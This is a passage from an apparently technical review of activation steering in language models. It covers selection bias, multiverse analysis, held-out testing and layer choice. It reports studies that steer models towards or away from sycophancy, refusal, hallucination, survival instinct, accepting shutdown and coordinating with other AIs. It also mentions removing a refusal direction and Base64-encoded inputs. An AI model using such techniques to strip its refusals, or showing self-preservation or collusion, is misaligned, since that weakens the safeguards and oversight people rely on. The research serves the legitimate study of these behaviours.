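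The comparison with a learning rate holds only for choices the operator controls. An operator can set the layer and strength before releasing a model, but can't control how users will word their questions. Choosing the judge that gives the highest score would change the measurement but not the model's behaviour, so it would not be tuning.

### Gains that hold across settings and models

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, argue generally for a stricter standard. They picture a researcher's choices as a decision tree with a different result at each leaf, and argue that a result found only at some leaves is not robust. They want papers to report results for all reasonable settings, not just disclose how the settings were chosen. They also suggest stating the range of settings in advance, as part of the hypothesis. The claim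 "this vector makes models more truthful at some layer between 10 and 20" is easier to confirm than "this vector makes models more truthful."

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind for steering in *Steering off Course*. They took three methods whose inventors had tried them on only a few models, and ran them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They searched for good settings in each model, so poor defaults cannot explain most of the failures they found.

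Only one of the three methods, DoLa, concerns truthfulness. It relies on the idea that factual knowledge enters a model's predictions in the later layers. For each new token, DoLa compares the predictions from an earlier layer with those from the final layer and promotes the tokens whose probability has grown most. It changes the output probabilities, not the activations, so it is related to activation steering but not strictly an example of it. Da Silva and colleagues tried four ranges of earlier layers, then six values of a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens.

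Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models and measured how often the true answer on TruthfulQA ranked first. At the best settings found, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family on which DoLa's inventors had reported their results, and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It did not change in five models and fell in the other three, with the largest drop, from 44% to 39%, in Qwen 2 72B. Results were similar at other settings. For DoLa, the choice of model mattered far more than the settings, and more tuning would probably not have helped. Da Silva and colleagues suggest this is because the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer in the models they examined, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to separate them.

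The original scoring also had a problem. The DoLa paper reported that the method raised the share of probability on true answers from 41% to 64% in Llama 7B. Its calculation treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a certain length. With proper probabilities, the share was 52%, so about half the reported gain disappeared.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are not directly connected with safety. Both compress a few worked examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, into a vector meant to make the model do the task without seeing examples. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, added at one layer. A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's own activation. Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks and compared each model's accuracy under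 steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. They searched every layer, and for function vectors they also tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level.

| Method | At least half of five-example accuracy | At least 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default heads and strength | 47% | 20% | 12% |
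| Function vectors, after the search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The search more than doubled the share of pairs in which function vectors reached the 90% level. This supports the tuning view, because someone who had tested only the defaults would have underrated the method. But almost half of the pairs fell short of that level, and about a quarter did not reach even half of the five-example accuracy. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, and the number of heads needed differed between models, so an operator could not simply copy settings from one model to another. In GPT-J, performance levelled off after about 10 heads, but in one version of Mistral 7B, function vectors had no effect on a task about capital cities until they included 128 heads.

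Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every combination, that newer models may behave differently and that they cannot explain why the models differ. They tested function vectors on only 50 word pairs per task. With so few pairs, the best of hundreds of settings will look somewhat better than it is, so the small sample probably made the method look more reliable. However, all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors.

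The study did not test contrastive activation addition, ITI or the removal of a refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction worked in all 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tried, so not every steering method fails on new models. A method that works in half of all models is still useful to an operator who can confirm that it works in theirs. The generality view is a stronger objection to broad claims about a method than to its use in a model where someone has tested it.

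### The dispute over reasonable specifications

Bell and Kampman ask for results from all reasonable settings, which leaves open what "reasonable" means. Social scientists argued over the same question in 2025, after *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) reported a very large multiverse. Its main case was the generosity of welfare states in 33 countries. Ganslmeier and Vlandas combined 262,143 sets of control variables with different groups of countries, periods, measures of generosity and statistical methods, which made 396 million regressions. Each regression estimates the effects of several variables at once, so this case alone produced 3.57 billion estimates. For most variables, only 20% to 40% of the estimates were statistically significant, and nearly all variables had many positive and many negative estimates. Ganslmeier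 and Vlandas concluded that results in the field depend heavily on modelling choices.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied in a letter that many of the regressions were not justified. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she argues that crossing specifications mechanically, and selecting them by how well they fit the data, severely overstates uncertainty. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman explain in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* how the reanalysis supports this. Once Auspurg had settled on the exact quantity to estimate, many of the regressions were no longer valid ways to estimate it, and these had produced much of the spread. Suppose strong unions raise social spending partly by helping left-wing parties win elections. A regression that controls for left-wing government leaves out that part of the unions' effect, so it estimates a different quantity.

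Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) point out in *Reply to Auspurg* that experts disagree about which modelling choices are justified. Some would test a theory of the welfare state on all OECD countries and others only on Western Europe. Democracy researchers use at least three rival indices. If one side's preferences decide which models count, the analysis may hide the disagreement it should reveal. They add that over 65% of the estimates of the link between union membership and social spending were insignificant even in Auspurg's restricted set. This is weak evidence of instability, because imprecise estimates can be insignificant and still agree on the size and direction of an effect.

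The point about expert disagreement is harder to answer. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other objected to some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. Both analyses were thorough, but the teams could not use the curves to settle which specifications to include.

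Part of the dispute is about how to read a multiverse. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish an estimate-centric reading, which averages the results or counts how many are significant while largely ignoring where each came from, from a specification-centric reading, which looks for the choices that change the result. They prefer the second and warn of an "illusion of probability", in which the most common result looks like the one most likely to be correct. They classify Ganslmeier and Vlandas's headline conclusion as estimate-centric and Ganslmeier and Vlandas's reply as closer to specification-centric. However, the original study also ranked the choices and found that the sample and the outcome measure mattered more than the control variables.

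An estimate-centric summary of a steering method might be that 60% of specifications raised truthfulness. That number depends on how many poor layers the researcher listed, and an operator can do little with it. A specification-centric summary might be that steering helped at the middle layers under every judge and did harm at the early ones, which an operator could use and a critic could check.

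### Strengths that make the text incoherent

A strong enough steering vector will make any model produce gibberish. If such strengths count as reasonable options, a researcher can make the results look as unstable as they like by adding more of them. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, a section of an online textbook, advises against this because we learn little when specifications that no reasonable person would propose fail. Truthfulness scores for gibberish also don't measure how often the model gives true answers, since gibberish asserts nothing false.

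Damaged models can also score well. Li and colleagues tried a version of ITI that selects individual numbers from the heads' outputs instead of whole heads. At its best strength, this version scored 55.3% for truth, ten points above standard ITI in the same comparison. But the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 2.16 to 4.01, which means the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell by a factor of about six. Yet its score for truth times informativeness was 39.2%, against 30.5% without steering. This setting would count as a success on a curve of either score, so leaving out damaged models can make a method look worse as well as better.

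The case for including these strengths is that researchers often cannot recognise them in advance. An operator who copies a published value to a new model may find out only from the output that it is too strong. Rohrer and colleagues argue that what belongs in a multiverse depends on its purpose. A multiverse used to criticise a research practice can include anything that researchers might plausibly have tried, while one used to estimate an effect should contain only specifications that estimate the same thing. A researcher should therefore exclude strengths that break the text when testing whether a vector makes usable answers more truthful, but keep them when studying what happens if operators borrow settings from published papers.

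Researchers should not use the safety score to decide which settings are reasonable, because they could then discard the failures and call the rest robust. A cleaner rule would be to set a limit on cross-entropy, measured on unrelated text, before the safety test and apply it to every layer and strength. The limit would still be a judgement, but critics could try other limits and see whether the conclusion changed.

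Rohrer and colleagues discuss a framework by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad that separates options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and options whose equivalence is uncertain. Two wordings of the same instruction are probably equivalent, but a strength that keeps the model's output coherent is not equivalent to one that makes it incoherent. The equivalence of layers is uncertain, because vectors from different layers may represent different things even when the same contrast pairs produced them. For uncertain choices, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running separate multiverse analyses, which here would mean one curve per layer. Rohrer and colleagues object that this makes the analysis harder to carry out and to read, and that researchers may label options equivalent when it suits their conclusion.

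### Where the views part and what they predict

The three views differ most on layer and strength, and least on fresh data. The table lists the requirements a steering result would have to meet under each view.

| Choice | Tuning view | Generality view | Justified-set view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The tuned setting must keep its gain on fresh questions | Fresh questions are not enough without other models and tasks | The fresh questions must test the same behaviour |
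| Layer | Tune it, and expect failure elsewhere | The gain should not depend on one layer that changes with each model | Include layers that earlier evidence makes plausible |
| Strength | Tune it to the user's needs | The gain should last over a range of strengths | Include strengths that leave the text coherent |
| Prompts | Tune the contrast pairs, but not the users' wording | The gain should survive new pairs and new wording | Include rewordings that keep the meaning |
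| Measures | Fix one good measure before tuning | Several measures should agree | Put only measures of the same quantity on one curve |

These requirements lead to different expectations about the shape of a specification curve. An article in Research Outreach describes three common patterns. Some results hold in every specification, some depend on one or two choices, and the most worrying rest on a "knife edge", appearing in perhaps one plausible specification in a hundred. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, illustrate the danger of a knife edge with a simulated set of 1,024 estimates. Of these, 42% were significantly positive and only 1% significantly negative, but a researcher convinced that the effect was negative could still have found a specification to support this.

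Supporters of the tuning view would expect a steep curve, with many failures on the left. They would also expect the large gains on the right to come from neighbouring layers and similar strengths, as the best results in the invented example came mostly from the late layer. Even on this view, it would be a bad sign if a gain at one strength disappeared at the next one up, because the search probably found a lucky setting or one too delicate to rely on.

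On the generality view, if broad claims about a method are justified, its curve should be above zero for most of its length, with results from every model spread along it. DoLa would fail this test because its results would form a long stretch near zero, with the original Llama 7B at the right-hand end and the largest Qwen model towards the left.

On the justified-set view, a wide curve will narrow once researchers remove the specifications that don't belong, as Auspurg reported for the welfare data. If the curve stays wide under a rule the researchers fixed beforehand, supporters of this view must accept that the method is fragile. On all three views, a gain that disappears when a researcher fixes the operating point and tests it on new questions of the same kind counts against the method.

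## Whether gains tuned on one set of data hold on another

The setting that scores best in a search usually owes part of its score to luck, so its score tends to fall on new questions. Researchers can measure this drop by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and testing the steered model on another. Two studies from 2026 did this for contrastive activation addition (CAA) and similar methods. CAA kept almost all of its effect on new questions from the same datasets, but its side effects on other abilities were harder to predict, and its effect was less reliable in free-form answers.

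### How choosing the best setting inflates its score

A steering setting with no real effect can look effective if it is the best of many tried on a small validation set (the questions set aside for choosing settings). Suppose a steered model gets about half of 50 validation questions right. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Suppose also that a researcher tries 110 combinations of layer and strength, the number Hundia and colleagues tried for each behaviour, and none has any real effect. If the 110 scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 18 points, above the true accuracy, so the best setting will seem to raise accuracy from 50% to 68%.

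This is selection bias. van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for it:

apparent gain of the best useless candidate ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

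Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of candidate settings, and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a candidate's score and the baseline's. The formula somewhat overestimates the bias, giving 22 points for the example above when σ = 0.5. But it shows that the number of questions affects the bias more than the number of settings does. Doubling the settings from 110 to 220 adds only 7% to the bias, while using four times as many questions halves it.

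Real searches usually produce less bias than this because the scores are not independent. All the settings are tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score, including the unsteered model's, and does not affect which setting scores highest. Neighbouring layers and strengths also tend to get the same questions right. If the errors in any two settings' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the bias in the example falls from 18 points to 9. With a correlation of 1, all the scores would rise and fall together, and choosing the highest would add no bias.

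Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the bias in their own AutoML system, which searches automatically for a good prediction model and had been choosing it on the test data. They recorded every candidate's test score and found that choosing this way inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the formula predicts. The bias also fades as the data grow. According to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), it builds up while several candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

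When attempts are scored on few questions, picking the best one can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. Giummarra and colleagues tested SkillOpt and GEPA, two programs that improve a model's written instructions by trial and error. Both appeared to raise scores on maths problems by 6.0 points. SkillOpt had made 20 attempts, scored on 50 problems. When Giummarra and colleagues simulated 20 attempts with no real effect, the best one typically gained 6.2 points, and SkillOpt's gain on 250 new problems was only 0.4. GEPA had tried three candidates on 100 problems. The best of three candidates with no real effect gained less than 4.9 points in 95% of simulations, and GEPA kept a gain of 4.4 points on the new problems.

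Testing on new questions removes the bias because they weren't used to choose the setting. The test score can still be too high or too low by chance, but on average it is right. This works only if the researcher doesn't adjust the setting in response to the score. If they lower the strength and test again on the same questions, those questions have become validation questions. When questions are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, as the two halves of TruthfulQA did in Li and colleagues' study.

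### A search with the settings frozen before the test

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind for steering. Raj applied CAA to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Every question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Raj steered each model both towards and away from each behaviour, which makes 56 cases.

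The questions for each behaviour were split into separate parts for building the vector, choosing the settings and the final test. Hallucination had 900, 300 and 300 questions, while the smallest set, on accepting correction, had 204, 68 and 68. To choose the layer, Raj first compared all layers at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried eight strengths between −2 and 2 at each of the nine layers around the best one.

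Raj then chose the strength while limiting damage to other abilities, as measured by three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (predicting how a described event continues). Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the loss in accuracy. A strength qualified under a given limit only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit on all three tests. Raj took the qualifying strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none qualified, and kept it fixed from then on.

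This produced 109 different operating points with nonzero strength. Their average gain was 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the test questions. The ranking of the gains was also nearly the same on both sets (rank correlation 0.945, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual gains differed by 1.9 points on average between the sets, and were higher on the test questions about as often as they were lower.

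The bias was probably this small because the gains were large compared with the noise and neighbouring settings had similar effects. A probability also varies less from question to question than a right-or-wrong score. In many cases the damage limit decided the strength, so Raj was not just picking the highest behavioural score. The test questions came from the same datasets as the validation questions, so the agreement shows only that the search did not exploit chance, and the vectors may not work on other kinds of question.

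The limits on damage held up less well. At the 1-point budget, Raj had to choose zero strength in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the remaining 24 operating points, 23 kept a clear effect on the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget on new questions from the three ability tests, and all 9 were among those that kept their effect. At the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 operating points kept their effect and stayed within the budget, and at 5 points 43 of 56 did.

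Much of the failure at the 1-point budget may be noise. Suppose steering changes 5% of a model's answers on 1,500 questions, about the size of these tests, and turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. The lower end of the confidence interval will then be about 1.1 points below the measured change. A harmless setting would have to show a slight improvement to pass. It would fail a single test more often than not, and would be even less likely to pass all three. The settings that passed the first time were therefore partly lucky, which is another case of selection bias, this time in the ability scores. Raj also warns that the low survival rate at this budget may reflect the cautious confidence limits more than real damage.

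Raj also checked whether the gains came from the behaviour's direction or from any push of that size. At each of the 109 operating points, Raj compared the steering vector with three kinds of matched control direction, 20 of each:

- random directions of the same length
- vectors built from the same contrast pairs with the labels shuffled, also rescaled to the same length
- random directions adjusted to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by as much as the steering vector did

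CAA's average gain was 12.4 points, while the average for each kind of control was within half a point of zero. CAA beat at least 19 of its 20 controls at 96% of the operating points when the controls were random directions, 84% when they were directions matched by their effect on predictions, and 72% when they were vectors made from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label vectors are probably harder to beat because one can still point partly in the behaviour's direction by chance, and rescaling it to full length enlarges that part. Raj tested the controls only at the layer and strength chosen for CAA, without searching for the best settings for each control. That would be a weakness on validation data, where CAA's chosen settings may have scored well partly by luck, but that luck does not carry over to new questions.

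### Other abilities, other questions and free answers

Raj then tested the operating points frozen at the 3-point budget on tasks not used in the search, and found two losses that an operator checking only the three protected tests would have missed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. Raj used only 64 of the problems, so the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, though the average is more reliable than any single case. Perplexity on WikiText, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%, with the largest rises where the relative strength was highest.

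The result most relevant to safety is on TruthfulQA, where Raj applied the hallucination vectors, unchanged, to 150 questions in two-option form. Steering away from hallucination raised the probability of the true answer by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen 2.5 the probability fell by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Steering towards hallucination lowered the probability in all four models, as intended. The gains from steering away from hallucination are safety gains on a test that Raj had not tuned for, but they are modest, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that some answers in the two-option format can be guessed from the wording alone.

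The effect of steering on sycophancy also carried over to new subjects, but more weakly. Raj built separate vectors from questions about language-technology research and questions about politics, then tested each on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and statistically clear in 9. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically had a little under half as much effect on the other. In Llama 3.1, for example, a vector built from research questions reduced sycophancy by 26.4 points on research questions and by 7.0 on political ones.

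The results were weakest for free-form answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated on a scale from 0 to 4 the answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, without being told which answers came from a steered model. The table shows the average ratings across the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
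| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination had made three of the models more truthful on two-option questions, but it slightly increased hallucination in free answers. The increase may be noise, because there were so few prompts and Raj did not check the judge's ratings against people's, but there is no sign of the intended reduction. Llama 3.1 also failed to stop writing on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination. Raj left those prompts out of the ratings, so the table understates the damage.

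### One strength for every behaviour and every input

Raj tuned the layer and strength separately for each behaviour, but an operator may want one setting that works for several behaviours and for inputs unlike those used in tuning. Ding, Hu and colleagues tested this harder requirement in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (March 2026). They used separate calibration questions to choose one layer for each model and one strength for each method in that model, then kept these settings for eight behaviours and several kinds of altered input.

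They compared CAA with three other methods that also add a vector to the residual stream at one layer. Their version of ITI uses the direction of a linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of text apart, whereas the original inference-time intervention edits selected attention heads. PCA and TopPC use principal component analysis to find the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, which need not be the direction that separates the behaviour from its opposite. PCA applies this analysis to the differences between paired texts, and TopPC applies it to representations from deeper layers. The chosen strength for CAA was 1 in every model. For the other methods it was 20, except in Gemma 7B, where it was 2.

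The next table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows refusal on unaltered questions.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | ITI | PCA | TopPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65 | 77 | 77 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67 | 75 | 75 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62 | 66 | 65 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemma 7B | 42 | 58 | 64 | 51 | 51 |

The pattern was similar for the other behaviours. Llama 2 7B has identical figures for hallucination and for accepting correction, which is probably a copying error. Without its hallucination result, 31 combinations of model and behaviour remain. CAA raised the probability of the target behaviour in all 31, ITI in 25, TopPC in 17 and PCA in 14. Many of the gains are only a few points, and most accuracies in the study are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each behaviour had only about 50 test questions. Even so, gains in all 31 combinations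 are strong evidence that CAA can work at one fixed strength across behaviours, at least on questions like those used to tune it.

CAA also did the least damage. In Llama 2 7B, it changed scores on each of four general-ability tests by an average of a point or less. PCA lowered the same model's scores by 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on MMLU. This may partly reflect how Ding and colleagues chose the strengths, since their selection formula gives higher scores for control over the behaviour and doesn't count losses elsewhere.

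They then changed the inputs or the data used to build the vectors. They rebuilt the vectors from 10% of the contrast pairs, told the model it was taking part in an official evaluation, or added a rule that it must always side with humans. They also relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translated the questions into Chinese, and encoded them in Base64, which turns text into seemingly random letters and digits. For refusal, CAA and ITI kept most of their scores under the mild changes. Using 10% of the pairs lowered their scores by at most one point in any model. The rule about siding with humans did more harm, and lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 77% to 63% with CAA and to 59% with ITI. PCA and TopPC, which had started lower, lost 5 to 14 points under the same rule.

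Encoding the questions in Base64 reduced every refusal score to between 46% and 51%. Ding and colleagues read this as a sign that steering is brittle, but a model that cannot decode the question would also score about 50% by guessing between the two options. Their robustness score divides the steered model's result on altered inputs by its result on the original ones. It leaves out the unsteered model's result on altered inputs, so a low score could mean either that steering failed or that the model did not understand the question.

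This affects their verdicts. Ding and colleagues set three "gates" that a method must pass:

- Control: the target answer must average at least 70% probability, with a gain of at least 15 points in probability and 5 in accuracy, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
- Usefulness: general ability may fall by no more than 2 points.
- Robustness: the method must keep at least 80% of its score under the worst alteration.

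They applied all three gates to refusal, with CAA and ITI in four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA passed the usefulness gate in all four models, and ITI passed it in none. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate, because its original score was low. Under Base64 its score fell from 58% to 48%, which is 83% of the original. A method that fell from 77% to chance would keep only about 65%. Without Base64, seven of the eight combinations pass the robustness gate.

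Whether a method passes the control gate depends just as much on the thresholds, which Ding and colleagues set by inspecting results on separate development data. CAA in Llama 2 7B reached 77% but failed partly because its gain was 12 points, short of the required 15. In Gemma 7B it gained 16 points but failed because it reached only 58%. The individual scores are therefore more informative than the pass or fail results. In those scores, CAA's effect at a fixed strength persists across several changes of input, but one added instruction can remove all of it in some models.

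### Giving each method the same chance to tune

Testing on held-out questions corrects the score of the setting a researcher has chosen, but it does not make a comparison fair if one method had many more settings to choose from. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting the best validation score a researcher should expect after trying a given number of settings. Suppose one method scores 50, 52, 54 or 70 depending on the setting, while another always scores 60. With one setting picked at random, the first method averages 56.5, which is below 60. With four random picks, its best score averages about 65, which is above 60. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on how many settings are tried.

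Unequal computing resources can distort a comparison more than selection on the test data does. In Zhang and Zhao's study, their system beat its rivals on 59.4% of a group of datasets under the original rules, when it could choose on the test data and ran for a median of 120 seconds despite a 60-second limit. When they stopped it from choosing on the test data and gave all systems equal computing resources, it won on only 34.3%. Selection on the test data explained 4.8 points of the 25.1-point fall, and the extra computing explained most of the rest.

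*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes permanently rescaling a small share of a model's weights so that it no longer obeys orders to lie, and compares this with steering. The score is the share of questions on which the model still gives the answer it believes after an order to lie. For steering, the researchers tried three layers and five strengths, or 15 options per model. They rejected any option that raised perplexity on ordinary text by more than 15% or failed two other checks. They then picked the best remaining option on half of the questions and reported its score on the other half.

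On LIARS' BENCH, a set of questions paired with instructions to deceive the user, steering raised the share of honest answers from 31.0% to 83.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 80.9% to 84.2% in Falcon3 3B. With the weight edit, the shares were 87.7% and 90.8%, respectively.

To see whether such leads could be chance, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew a new set of test questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputed the lead. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Both methods answer the same questions in every draw, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The interval does not account for variation between the random seeds used to generate answers. In an earlier version of the comparison, the edit's lead in one model, Phi-4-mini, was 6.9 points with one seed and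 0.8 with another. The interval also does not account for the different settings that another validation set might have led to.

The methods also had unequal tuning budgets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had 30 options for the weight edit (five families of prompts at six strengths), 15 for steering, and three wordings for a simple instruction to be honest. They document this difference and tested part of it. When they chose the prompt family separately for each model, the edit led the best alternative for that model by 4.3 points on average (interval 2.1 to 6.5). When they used the same family for every model, the lead was 1.8 points (interval −0.4 to 4.1). On a second test of instructed lying, the lead changed from 2.9 points to −0.3. Much of the advantage therefore came from adapting the prompts to the model, which steering could not do because its vectors always came from one prompt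 family.

They also added options after the first test runs, because some methods had no acceptable setting and some of the best settings lay at the edge of the range. They still chose settings on validation data, and the wider range of edit strengths hardly changed the lead. Another 15 options, which steered several layers at once, raised the average honest share for steering by 2.4 points on LIARS' BENCH and lowered it by 0.6 points on the second test. More tuning of layer and strength would probably not have closed the gap, but choosing among prompt families might have.

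### What a frozen setting leaves untested

If a gain holds on new questions, luck in the search cannot explain it. CAA's gains hold well on new two-option questions from the datasets used to tune it. This is most of what supporters of the tuning view ask for, but a researcher who tests only one fixed combination of layer, strength and prompt learns nothing new about the others.

The settings closest to the chosen one matter most in practice, because a gain confined to a single setting may not survive a small change to the model or its prompts. Ding and colleagues partly account for this by preferring the strength whose neighbours also do well when two strengths score almost equally in calibration. A direct test would freeze the chosen setting and its neighbours, score them all once on new questions and report every result. Until researchers do that, the tuning grids are the main evidence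 on neighbouring settings. For CAA, those grids are probably a fair guide, since choosing the best setting added only about a tenth of a point to the average gain in Raj's study.

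## How much the gain depends on the layer

The same steering method can make a model more honest when applied at one layer and do nothing, or do harm, when applied several layers later. But for most of the behaviours researchers have tested, a run of neighbouring layers works nearly as well as the best one. That run usually lies between a third and two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers can often locate it from measurements on the contrast pairs before scoring any steered answers, though these measurements are less reliable for hallucination.

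### Why depth matters

A steering vector can work at a layer only if the model already represents the concept there. Otherwise, the difference in activations between the two prompts in a contrast pair reflects little more than their wording. There must also be enough layers left for the model to turn the altered activation into a different answer.

Both limits are visible in an experiment by Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, who used steering to produce honest answers that a judge could compare with a model's original ones. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, instructions to manipulate the user. For each layer they trained a separate vector on one example, adjusting it until the model favoured an honest answer despite the instruction. They then measured the surprisal of ready-made honest and manipulative answers:

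surprisal = −(1/T) Σ log pₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the steered model gives to token t. A low surprisal means the model gives the answer's tokens high probabilities.

Steering worked best at layers 8 to 13, where honest answers had a surprisal below 1 (a typical token probability above 37%) and manipulative answers were less likely. The vectors still favoured honest answers up to layer 17, but beyond that manipulative answers became more likely again. In the earliest layers, both kinds of answer became unlikely, which suggests that the edit was damaging the text.

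The best layers are also the ones where the model begins to process honest and manipulative prompts differently. Up to layer 7, the activations for the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By layer 15, the similarity had fallen to about 0.75. These measurements used one training example per vector and answers the model had written earlier without steering. However, Eshuijs and colleagues also had the model write answers with steering at layer 10. In the nine categories of manipulation they kept after checking their data, people judged the unsteered answer more manipulative in 89% of comparisons.

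Much later layers can be best when the task is to change a single word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, also used Gemma 2 2B, with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". Steering at the middle layer had no effect on these factual completions, but steering at around layer 22 worked. To explain this, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. The linear accessibility of a concept at layer ℓ is

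A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer ℓ ranks the correct token first

Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to recover answers that the logit lens misses. At layer 15, this network found the correct token for more than 70% of prompts, while the logit lens found it for none. The layer contained the information, but not yet in a form that a simple vector could push towards the output. Billa therefore expects difference-in-means steering to work only where the logit lens can already recover the answer.

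The two results are compatible. A late edit can raise the probability of one word almost directly, whereas making an answer honest means changing its content, which probably requires more layers after the edit. Refusal resembles honesty in this respect. Billa found that the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly and that steering there worked.

### Choosing a layer from the contrast pairs

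Hundia and colleagues tested whether the contrast pairs alone can show where to steer. They used the discriminability index d′, which Joschka Braun and colleagues had introduced to predict which behaviours a vector can control. It measures how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector v. Each activation a first gets a position on that line:

κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two group averages. Then

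d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½ (var κ⁺ + var κ⁻))

The scaling places the group averages at +1 and −1, so the numerator is always 2 and d′ depends only on the spread within each group. A standard deviation of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1 and little overlap between the groups, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of overlap. Researchers already record these activations to build the vector, so they can compute d′ for every layer without running the model again.

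The experiment covered sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards and accepting correction, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. For each of 22 layers, Hundia and colleagues used validation questions to choose the best of five strengths, so that no layer was judged at a strength better suited to another. They compared three ways to choose the layer: sweeping all 22 layers (110 steered runs), taking the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs), and taking whichever of the three layers with the highest d′ did best on validation (15 runs).

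The table gives the median gain across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, calculated from the published scores. Gains are in percentage points for multiple choice and in points on a judge's 0-to-100 scale for free answers. The last column gives the median share of the full sweep's gain that the highest-d′ layer and the best of the top three each recovered.

| Activations used for the vector | Full sweep | Highest d′ | Best of top three | Share recovered |
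|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 32 | 22 | 32 | 83% / 97% |
| Free answers: average over the response | 55 | 52 | 55 | 89% / 100% |
| Free answers: last token before the response | 58 | 41 | 51 | 80% / 99% |
| Free answers: last token of the response | 33 | 16 | 26 | 33% / 90% |

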